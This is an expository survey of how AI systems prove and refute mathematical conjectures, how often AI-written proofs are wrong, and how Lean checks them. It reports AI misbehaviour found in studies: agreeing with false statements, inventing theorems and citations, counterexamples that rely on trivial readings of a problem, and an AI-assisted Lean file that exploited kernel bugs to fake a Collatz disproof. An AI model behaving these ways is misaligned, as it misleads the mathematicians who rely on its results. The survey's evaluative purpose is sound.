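| For a fixed k, different numbers n give different sums of 1/(d + k) over the divisors d of n | Sun, 2015 | 1,829 |
| Fewer than 2(pₙ − 1) terms of 2 − 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3, … are enough to leave every remainder on division by n, where pₙ is the nth prime | Sun, 2013 | 550,172 |
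| Apart from n below 11 and three listed exceptions, 2n − 1 = p + 2ˣ + 7 × 2ʸ for some prime p with remainder 5 on division by 6 | Sun, 2009 | 716,993,899 |
| Every n above 1 is a sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126, … | Sun, 2018 | 800,322,180 |
| n divides 1 + gcd(1, n) + gcd(2, n) + … + gcd(n, n) only if n is 1 or a prime | Thomas Ordowski, 2014 | 23,492,890,653,051 |

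We can check the second row by hand. With k = 31, the divisors of 5 give 1/32 + 1/36. The divisors of 1,829 are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, which give 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860. The last three fractions add up to 1/36, so the two sums are equal.

Checking the first conjecture took a lot of computation, because some of the candidates for n = 1,408 have nearly 1,400 digits. But a heuristic argument would have cast doubt on it. The candidates grow so fast that, by Gauss's estimate, the expected number of primes among them stays in single figures however large n gets. If that number were seven, for example, about one n in 1,100 would have no prime among its candidates by chance. For Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, the expected number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes keeps growing as the even number grows.

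The counterexample at 800,322,180 is easier to find. Only 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, so there are 136 ways to choose two of them (repeats allowed), and the amount left over is never a sum of two squares. An ordinary computer can check every number up to 800 million this way, but apparently nobody had done so in the eight years between Sun proposing the conjecture and Claude refuting it for about $7.

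Testing numbers in order would be a slow way to find the last counterexample in the table. If n is a prime p, the greatest common divisors add up to 2p − 1, and adding 1 gives 2p, which p divides. If n is a product of different primes, the greatest common divisors add up to the product of their values of 2p − 1. The counterexample is

n = 3 × 37 × 43 × 42,307 × 116,341,

and the corresponding product, 5 × 73 × 85 × 84,613 × 232,681, is exactly 26n − 1. Someone who knows this rule can search through combinations of primes and skip nearly all of the 23 trillion smaller numbers.

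These results also help estimate where a counterexample would appear if a conjecture is false, which is what made the Bayesian calculation for Goldbach's conjecture so uncertain. Eight of the 17 numbers are below a million and 12 are below a billion. If counterexamples to false conjectures of this kind were always distributed this way, someone who starts out 50% confident that a conjecture is true should become about 65% confident after a check up to a million finds no counterexample, and about 77% confident after a check up to a billion finds none.

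Even these modest increases are probably too large, because the 17 numbers leave out any counterexamples that the models could not find and verify. A few of the numbers might not be the smallest counterexample to their conjecture, which would bias the estimate the other way.

### Conjectures that AI can refute but not prove

Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, but only 11 of the 100 expensive results are about conjectures listed under Sun's name. The models refuted seven of these and proved four, though two of the four proofs show only that one unproved statement would imply others. Peter Bala proposed 17 of the conjectures in the same hundred, and the models proved 16.

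This doesn't mean that Bala is a better judge of what is true. In most of Bala's conjectures, two terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a high power of a prime. Mathematicians have proved many similar statements, such as Wolstenholme's theorem, and the models could adapt the standard methods. Under many of Sun's conjectures, which resemble Goldbach's, every number beyond some point has a representation involving primes. A single number can refute such a conjecture, but proving it may be as hard as proving Goldbach's. A model working through a long list of these would therefore report mostly refutations even if nearly all the conjectures were true.

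The 24% share of refutations therefore depends partly on which conjectures Gemini selected. A list with more of Sun's conjectures and fewer of Bala's would probably have produced fewer results and a higher share of refutations.

### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from newly posted mathematics preprints. They first used language models to filter out conjectures that seemed already settled, which left 1,924. They then sampled 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not count for more than the others.

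OpenAI's models then made up to three attempts at each conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each one first, with access to the whole paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the conjectures that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left after that. Each later model also received the earlier attempts. A typical attempt cost between $0.40 and $1.70.

| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Counterexamples as a share of both |
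|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Second | 118 | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Third | 92 | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| Total | | 70 | 55 | 56% |

The share of counterexamples falls in the last attempt, as we would expect if false conjectures with simple counterexamples are the easiest to settle. But the third model was also stronger, which may have helped it more with proofs than with counterexamples. 17 results are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

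No mathematician with the relevant expertise checked these results. Instead, Jenne and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model that produced each result review it. The reviewer accepted all of the third-attempt results and 80% to 85% of the earlier ones, which leaves roughly 58 counterexamples. Jenne and colleagues warn that the two copies may make the same mathematical errors, and that nobody should treat their numbers as a rate of newly solved problems.

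They also asked the models how original the accepted counterexamples were. About 60% of those from the first two attempts were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try. They included a ring of five points, the complete graph on five points (in which every two points are joined) and the trivial group (which has only one element). The rest came from standard constructions. In the third attempt, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious choice.

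Such simple counterexamples may not refute what the mathematicians meant. One model presented a graph with a single point as a "literal counterexample". According to the AI reviewer, another counterexample relied on a missing geometric hypothesis, and a third revealed a mismatch of conventions. Jenne and colleagues found that cases like these made up a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two attempts, partly because authors often state assumptions elsewhere in a paper or leave them out when specialists take them for granted.

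Some of the proofs were also less of an achievement than they seemed. Nine were of conjectures that someone had already settled in a revised version of the paper or a later preprint, although three of these proofs contained an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from known theorems. So neither column of the table measures how often models settle questions that specialists had tried and failed to answer.

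Because the sample is random, we can still put limits on how many conjectures of this kind are false. If all 125 proposed results are correct, at least 70 of the 200 conjectures (35%) are false as written. The share could be as high as 72.5% if all 75 unsettled conjectures are also false. Counting only the counterexamples that passed the AI review lowers the minimum to about 29%. If half of those work only because of careless wording, about 15% of the sample is known to be false as intended. The figure of one half is a guess, because nobody has asked the original authors what they meant.

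Even 15% would be a high rate for famous conjectures, but Jenne and colleagues point out that a conjecture in a research paper may be a problem nobody has attempted, or one on which its authors expect quick progress. Few of these conjectures have been through the decades of attempted refutation that people mean when they say a conjecture has survived.

### Long attempts that fail

Attempts that settled nothing often looked close to succeeding. In the third round, the median unfinished attempt contained eight statements with proofs. Jenne and colleagues compared the unfinished attempts that the next model completed with those it did not. Neither the number of words nor the number of proved statements predicted which attempts the next model would complete. The attempts that stayed unfinished were typically as long as the others or longer.

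Tsoukalas and colleagues give a possible explanation from their work with Lean. They examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs from a sample of problems that their system had failed to solve. Often the system had put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't stop it. In several other cases, it left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result, but no such result existed. A proof sketch can therefore have many correct steps and be no closer to a solution.

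Seven of the 11 proofs from the third round built on earlier attempts, and the other four took a new approach. But in one attempt, the third model reported that an inequality central to the previous attempt was false. Someone who receives an unfinished AI proof should first check whether the remaining unproved statement is any easier than the conjecture. The amount of finished work is a poor guide to how likely the conjecture is to be true or how soon someone will prove it.

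### The Erdős problems

The Erdős problems have a longer record. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 576 resolved problems among the 1,221 in the database that Bloom and Tao maintain, as of 17 October 2026. Mathematicians and AI systems had proved 336, disproved 139 and solved 101 in some other way. Of the 475 that they proved or disproved, 29% were disproved.

The count covers decades of human work and doesn't separate out the AI results. The database had 224 more resolved problems than in September 2025, but 54 problems were already solved when they were added. The database was also out of date. *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that only one problem was changed to resolved in the 38 days before the count, even though OpenAI had released solutions to many on 6 October.

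People or AI systems had written Lean versions of 97 of the 139 disproofs, but of only 183 of the 336 proofs. The share of disproofs is therefore higher, at 35%, if only results with Lean versions are counted. Machine-checked results may thus overrepresent false conjectures. A plausible reason is that many disproofs consist of a single example and a calculation, which are easier to formalize than a long general argument.

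Whether a result counts as a disproof can also depend on how Erdős phrased the problem. Problem 74 is about coloring the points of a graph so that any two joined points have different colors. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that some infinite graph needs infinitely many colors, even though any n of its points would need only two after we delete a very small number of lines. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colors always suffice if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with n. This counts as a disproof, although it is a general theorem rather than a counterexample. The same theorem would have been a proof if Erdős and his colleagues had guessed the opposite.

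Another obstacle is that the problems vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that many had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. For a harder test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and most had received a great deal of attention.

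With a limit of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. Four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, spending more than $220,000 in all, which brought the total to three proofs and two disproofs.

The second disproof is of Problem 1, which dates from 1931. Suppose we choose n whole numbers from 1 to N so that no two selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, so N can be as small as half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Tom Bohman had already brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and the best proved lower bound on N was about 2ⁿ/√n, so the evidence left plenty of room for the conjecture to be false. GPT-6 Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as we like, though its proof doesn't say how large n must be.

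We can infer very little about how often famous conjectures are false from two disproofs in five results. If only 10% of the conjectures that AI can settle were false, there would be an 8% chance of at least two disproofs among five. If 80% were false, there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer. By 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Counting the proofs and disproofs among the 17 would narrow the range of plausible rates for conjectures within reach of current methods. We could infer much less from that count about the other 51, which are probably harder and may include true statements that nobody yet knows how to prove.

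## How often AI-written proofs are wrong, and who notices

An AI reviewer accepted most of the results that OpenAI's models proposed for the random sample of 200 conjectures, but no specialist graded them. Specialists who graded other AI-written proofs have passed anywhere from none to nine in ten, depending on the model, the problems and how many attempts the system discarded first.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

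In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's database listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, then reviews and revises it. Candidate solutions to 212 problems passed Aletheia's own review. Tony Feng and colleagues report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

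| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the candidates, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but most of those relied on an easy reading of the problem, like the "literal" counterexamples to conjectures from recent papers. Most of the 13 good answers turned out to be for problems already solved in the literature. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own.

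The counts also allow a rough estimate of how often Aletheia's reviewer passed wrong proofs. If it rejected one wrong proof for each of the other 488 problems, it passed 137 of 625 wrong proofs, or 22%. If it rejected fewer, the rate was higher.

### First Proof, counted by answer

For the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, the organizers published ten questions from their own research and posted the answers in encrypted form (*First Proof*, 2026). They did not grade the entries, so the scores come from entrants and volunteers. One of the problem authors says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and a public Gemini model solved two of the ten. Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five and that Aletheia solved six and gave no answer to the other four.

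The OpenAI figure is hard to interpret because people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. The company had also thought a sixth solution was correct until outside mathematicians examined it.

For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. Two or three specialists from a group of 30 graded each answer without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). An answer with a mistake could still pass if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix. Correct answers passed even if they were badly written.

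| System | Main model | Answers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| Total | | 39 | 17 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer, but only 44% of the answers passed. Technical faults disrupted Momus, and without it 16 of 29 answers passed, or 55%. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a server error, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

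At least five of the failing answers included a statement that they were incomplete. Half of the other 34 answers, which appeared to be complete proofs, were correct.

The failing answers tended to go wrong at the hardest step. Referees often found that a system had written out the routine parts in detail, then described the crucial claim as standard or cited a paper that did not contain it. On Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. That paper contains no such result. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates the concept in that setting.

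Other errors were less obvious. On Problem 5, about a randomly forced equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a theorem as if it held at every point, when it holds only at almost every point. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this mistake.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten new problems correctly, and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, answered nine. MerLean, which also used Astra, answered only four, so adding software around a model does not always help. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, had major errors in every answer.

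The organizers now gave wrong answers negative scores, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Altogether, 23 of 45 submitted answers were correct.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, advise against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate because the problems and scoring changed, and the maximum length of the known solutions increased from eight pages to 12. The rise from five correct answers to seven for OpenAI's model also proves little by itself. If the older and newer models each had a 60% chance of solving each problem, the newer one would still solve at least two more problems than the older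 one about 25% of the time.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The evidence about the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October is much patchier. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 problems, 42% had a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

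By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Those 17 make up 2.4% of the release, which we should treat as a minimum, since few people could have read much of it in four days. The figure also counts affected manuscripts rather than separate errors. Retraction Watch reports that a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

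Other results in the release depend on one another in the same way. For example, Leech and colleagues note that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new theorems from the release. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 73%.

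Liu reports that OSVerify, a reviewing system built by Liu's team and run on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. If these were a random sample, at least three quarters of the manuscripts they were drawn from would probably contain a mistake. But a mistake can be anything from a wrong constant to an invalid theorem, so this does not imply that three quarters of the results are false. And if the preprints were chosen because they looked doubtful, we can infer little from them about the rest.

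*What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues new techniques from the release. It includes checks of selected statements and identities, but nobody compiled the Lean files for the study, so we cannot use its findings to determine what share of the proofs are correct.

### Requests to prove false statements

Most graded tests use statements that someone has already proved. In research, the person asking often does not know whether the statement is true. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². The model should give this counterexample rather than write a false proof.

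*BrokenMath* (2025), by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, tested how often language models go along with false mathematical statements. The researchers took theorems and problems from recent competitions, had a language model change each one into a plausible false statement, and had an expert review the results, which gave them 504 problems. They then asked models to solve these problems without telling them that anything was wrong. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so about 70% of the time. Models did this more often when they could not solve the original, true version of the problem.

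This last result is worrying for anyone working on open conjectures, which are hard by definition. Suppose someone submits 1,000 conjectures, half of them false, to a model that offers proofs of 29% of the false ones and correctly proves 20% of the true ones. The model will produce 145 proofs of false statements and 100 correct proofs, so 59% of its proofs will be wrong. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5, but the calculation shows why a success rate on true statements is not enough to judge a proof of an open conjecture.

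First Proof's second round included a few tests of this kind because some questions did not reveal the answer. Problem 1 asked whether a certain mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. Momus also tried to prove a false statement on Problem 8, and on Problem 3 it gave the wrong range of probabilities for which an inequality always holds. Problem 7 asked whether every space of a certain kind can be continuously shrunk to a point, and all four systems correctly answered no, with counterexamples.

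The wording of a request may matter too. The prompt that OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told the model to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof. That instruction may have led to the invented theorem on Problem 4. ProofCouncil also failed on Problem 4, but stated clearly that it had not proved the main result.

### How mathematicians judge proofs

The figures above treat the referees' verdicts as correct, but mathematicians can disagree about even a short proof. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. The argument goes roughly as follows:

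1. For every k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant.
2. By choosing the constant suitably, we can write this as (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).
3. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, so the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

The conclusion is true, but step 3 assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which holds here but not in general. About 27% of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

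Some mathematicians who accepted the argument might have overlooked the gap, but most kept their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection that others had raised. The two groups seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, which more careful reading would not resolve.

The author's name can also influence readers. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found in 2009 that research mathematicians rated some arguments more persuasive when they knew a famous mathematician had written them. One was a heuristic argument by Gowers that the digits of π contain a million 7s in a row. The researchers concluded that a name matters only when readers are unsure about an argument. An AI-written proof has no such author, although a company's reputation might have a similar effect.

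First Proof's referees seem to have agreed much more than the mathematicians in the 2013 experiment. The editors' summaries describe some disagreement over how much repair an answer needed, but no case where one referee would have passed an answer that another would have failed. This may be because many of the failing answers had no real argument at the crucial point. The referees also worked in the same building, could ask one another mathematical questions, and had a common rule for borderline cases.

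A different grading rule would change the results considerably. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two policies. Under one, a missing nontrivial argument is a serious fault even if the strategy is clear. Under the other, the same gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail.

In First Proof's second round, only five of the 39 answers were essentially flawless. Another 12 needed minor revisions, in several cases only because of poor citations, and three more needed major revisions. The success rate is 13% if only the essentially flawless answers count, 44% if those needing minor revisions are included, and 51% if those needing major revisions are included too. Comparing two success rates therefore requires knowing whether the graders treated a gap as an error.

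Referees also miss mistakes in human work, though they catch some. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how Nick Katz, as a referee, found a serious gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993. Katz found it by asking questions, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. The paper also describes decades of celebrated work by Italian geometers, some of which was false even though referees had approved it.

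*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals. Its developers translated statements from the papers into Lean, reviewed the translations, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes. The models found that seven papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists might have supplied them without noticing. In another 11 cases, the models found mistakes in the Lean statements that the human reviewers had missed.

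### How well AI reviewers do

A reviewer can pass a wrong proof or reject a correct one. To judge a reviewer, we need both its hit rate (the share of flawed proofs it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct proofs it flags). Most published tests give only part of this information.

AI models were poor at grading proofs in early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave several models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and human judges awarded nearly all the models less than 5% of the points. When o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the same solutions, they gave scores up to 20 times as high. Models then quickly improved at writing proofs, and in July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

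Some reviewers built on later models are rarely wrong when they accept a proof. In *QED* (2026), a GPT-5.5 reviewer examined 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17. The projects' specialists also accepted all 17. The sample is small, so up to about 16% of the proofs that such a reviewer accepts could still be wrong.

The reviewer rejected 197 proofs. If at least 100 of them were wrong, a reviewer that passed 3% of wrong proofs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing none of them. This suggests that it caught more than 97% of wrong proofs, much better than Aletheia's reviewer a few months earlier. But we don't know how many of the 197 were correct, so the share of correct proofs it rejected could be anything from negligible to very high.

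In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new proofs of Euclid's propositions three separate times, without seeing the traditional proofs. An AI judge flagged 29 errors, and experts confirmed 26 of them. The three mistaken reports are about 10% of those flagged, whereas the false-alarm rate would be three divided by the number of correct proofs. To assess the judge, we would also need to know how many errors it missed.

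*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 proofs with known flaws, taken from withdrawn submissions to a machine-learning conference, and on 13 proofs that human reviewers had called correct. The model scored the worst problem in each proof from 0 to 10. To keep it from inventing problems, it was told to quote the faulty passage exactly and to consider first whether a missing assumption was established elsewhere. A flawed proof received a higher score than a sound one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but they are far from reliable enough to replace reading them.

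First Proof's second round also provides test material, because the referees' reports identify specific errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs from that round, of which three are correct and 13 contain a total of 24 known errors. A reviewer that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time, so accuracy alone is a nearly meaningless measure here. And because only three proofs are correct, each wrongful rejection would raise the measured false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

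### Errors that writer and reviewer share

People often ask a second AI model to check the first and feel reassured when the two agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. The imaginary referee described earlier passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all submitted proofs are correct, a proof that this referee passes has an 83% chance of being correct.

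If a second referee with the same rates also passes the proof, and the two referees' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the proof is correct rises to 96%. If the second referee always reaches the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 83%. If the second overlooks 70% of the errors that the first overlooked, but their mistakes about correct proofs are unrelated, it rises only to 87%.

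Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook many of the same errors. If a model writes a false lemma because the lemma resembles true results it has seen, a fresh copy may accept the lemma for the same reason. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they learn from many of the same papers and textbooks.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system, which uses the same model, shared an error on Problem 3 of First Proof's second round. Both answers relied on the same two kinds of lemma, one comparing weighted sums of random bits with simpler sums and the other bounding a binomial probability. Both attributed the lemmas to sources that do not appear to contain them, and the referees found a counterexample to UCLA's version of the first. Someone who saw both answers might have taken the agreement as a sign that the lemmas were well known.

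The same two systems solved the same five problems and failed on the other five, although the UCLA system cost $4,799 to run and ChatGPT cost $117. Problems differ in difficulty, so even unrelated systems would agree more often than chance. But ProofCouncil, which also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, solved Problems 3 and 5, where both of the others failed. Systems that share a model are therefore more likely to make the same errors, but they don't always do so.

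Liu reports a similar problem with AI reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a draft about elliptic curves in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it once in 4,096 times. Either the error was very hard to spot, or the models tended to miss the same kind of error. OSVerify uses one agent to propose errors and another to check whether they are real, so a different procedure may help more than a newer model. But this is a single example, chosen by someone whose team built the tool.

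The best measurements of how often AI reviewers miss the same errors come from psychology. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because their findings were only partly correlated. The seven errors that every system missed all came from deleting information. If AI reviewers of mathematics have the same weakness, they may notice a false sentence more easily than a missing case or assumption. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which usually increase when several reviewers' findings are pooled.

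Many systems also let the model retry until the reviewer approves a proof, which makes a wrong proof more likely to pass. If a model cannot solve a problem and writes ten different wrong proofs, and the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of passing each, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. A user who sees only the accepted proof may assume that it passed a single review, when it was selected from several attempts because the reviewer missed its error. Knowing the number of rejected attempts would help the user judge how much to trust the approval.

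### Whether good writing is still a sign

Klowden and Tao warned that an AI-written proof can be badly wrong without the superficial mistakes that used to reveal bad proofs. The editors' summaries from First Proof's second round allow a rough test of this, because they include comments on the answers' writing. Referees clearly praised the writing in four of the 17 passing answers and criticized it in ten. Of the 22 failing answers, they praised the writing in one and criticized it in six, and said little about the writing in the rest. The numbers are small, and referees may say less about style once they know that a proof is wrong. Still, rejecting answers for poor writing would have excluded more than half of the correct ones.

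Referees praised only one failing answer, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8. They called it lucid, but it replaced the most important step with a vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations. They found the same model's solution to Problem 6 correct in every detail but "not well written", and thought the UCLA system's correct solution to Problem 7 was below publication standard.

Among the stronger systems, how well a proof is written seems to have little to do with whether it is correct. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems in October, but a third of its answers received negative scores for exposition. Bad writing can still be a sign of a weak system. Momus passed only one problem, and on two others it wrote sentences that the referees could not parse or called nonsensical.

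Citations were a better guide. In the second round, referees found a wrong or invented citation in 13 of the 39 answers. Ten of those 13 failed, compared with 12 of the other 26. The connection is partly automatic, since a false citation was sometimes the step that broke the proof. Referees may also have checked citations more carefully in answers they already distrusted. Failing to credit earlier work had no such connection with error. Of the 11 answers whose only citation problem was missing credit, eight passed.

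## What a machine-checked proof settles

A program verifies every step of a machine-checked proof, so the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well they wrote it. But the program could have a bug, the proof could use an axiom it shouldn't, or the formal statement could differ from the one the mathematician had in mind.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type ℕ, which stands for the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

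```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The part before the symbol := states that n + n is even for every natural number n, and the part after it is the proof. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The kernel then works as follows:

1. It replaces "n + n is even" with the definition, so the proof has to supply a number r and a proof that n + n = r + r.
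2. The proof supplies n as the number r, and n has the right type.
3. It supplies rfl as the proof of the equation. This works whenever both sides are the same, and here both are n + n, so the kernel accepts.

If the proof had supplied n + 1 instead of n, the two sides would have differed and the kernel would have rejected it. Longer proofs combine many such steps. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. People and AI systems rarely write out every step. Instead, they call programs known as tactics, which search for the steps. The kernel rechecks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in the tactic does not cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

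Most Lean proofs also use three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets us treat equivalent objects as equal, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 result that set theory can be translated into a logic like Lean's and back, if we assume, beyond the usual axioms, that some very large infinite sets exist. Someone who trusts set theory therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

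An author can add axioms to Lean's own, including the conjecture itself. The word "sorry" fills any gap in a proof by adding an axiom that proves whatever is missing. Added axioms are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. An AI system might also tamper with Mathlib or quietly change the statement. To guard against both in OEIS Open, Adamczewski recompiled each submission on a clean copy of Lean that the model couldn't reach, then compared its statement with a separate copy of the original.

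A check also applies to a particular version of the software. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that moving several collections of proofs to a common version of Lean and Mathlib lost 67% of the solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems and 11% of the solutions to Putnam competition problems. Those theorems are still true, but rechecking the lost proofs requires the older software.

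### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. The file had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers released a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

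Many people recheck important proofs with nanoda, a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in another language. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug that its developers had since fixed. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, since the file needed two different bugs to pass both checks. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is more skeptical. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

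Paulson's point is weaker than it sounds, because people had found few such errors before 2026, so independent checkers had few to catch. But two checkers offer less protection against a file designed to fool both than against an accidental mistake. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that the number of bugs found in proof checkers spiked that year because AI models had become good at finding them. He had not yet seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to.

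Breitner responded by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, together with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem if set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A compiler bug could also still cause errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false theorem is now unlikely to pass all of these checkers, so a mistake is much more likely to be in the formal statement.

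### Proofs of the wrong statement

A mistake in a formal statement can be tiny. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a file containing the expression 12 to the power 1/7. Lean treated 1 and 7 as natural numbers and rounded the quotient down to 0, so the expression became 1 instead of about 1.43. The kernel can't detect such a mistake because the formula is still meaningful.

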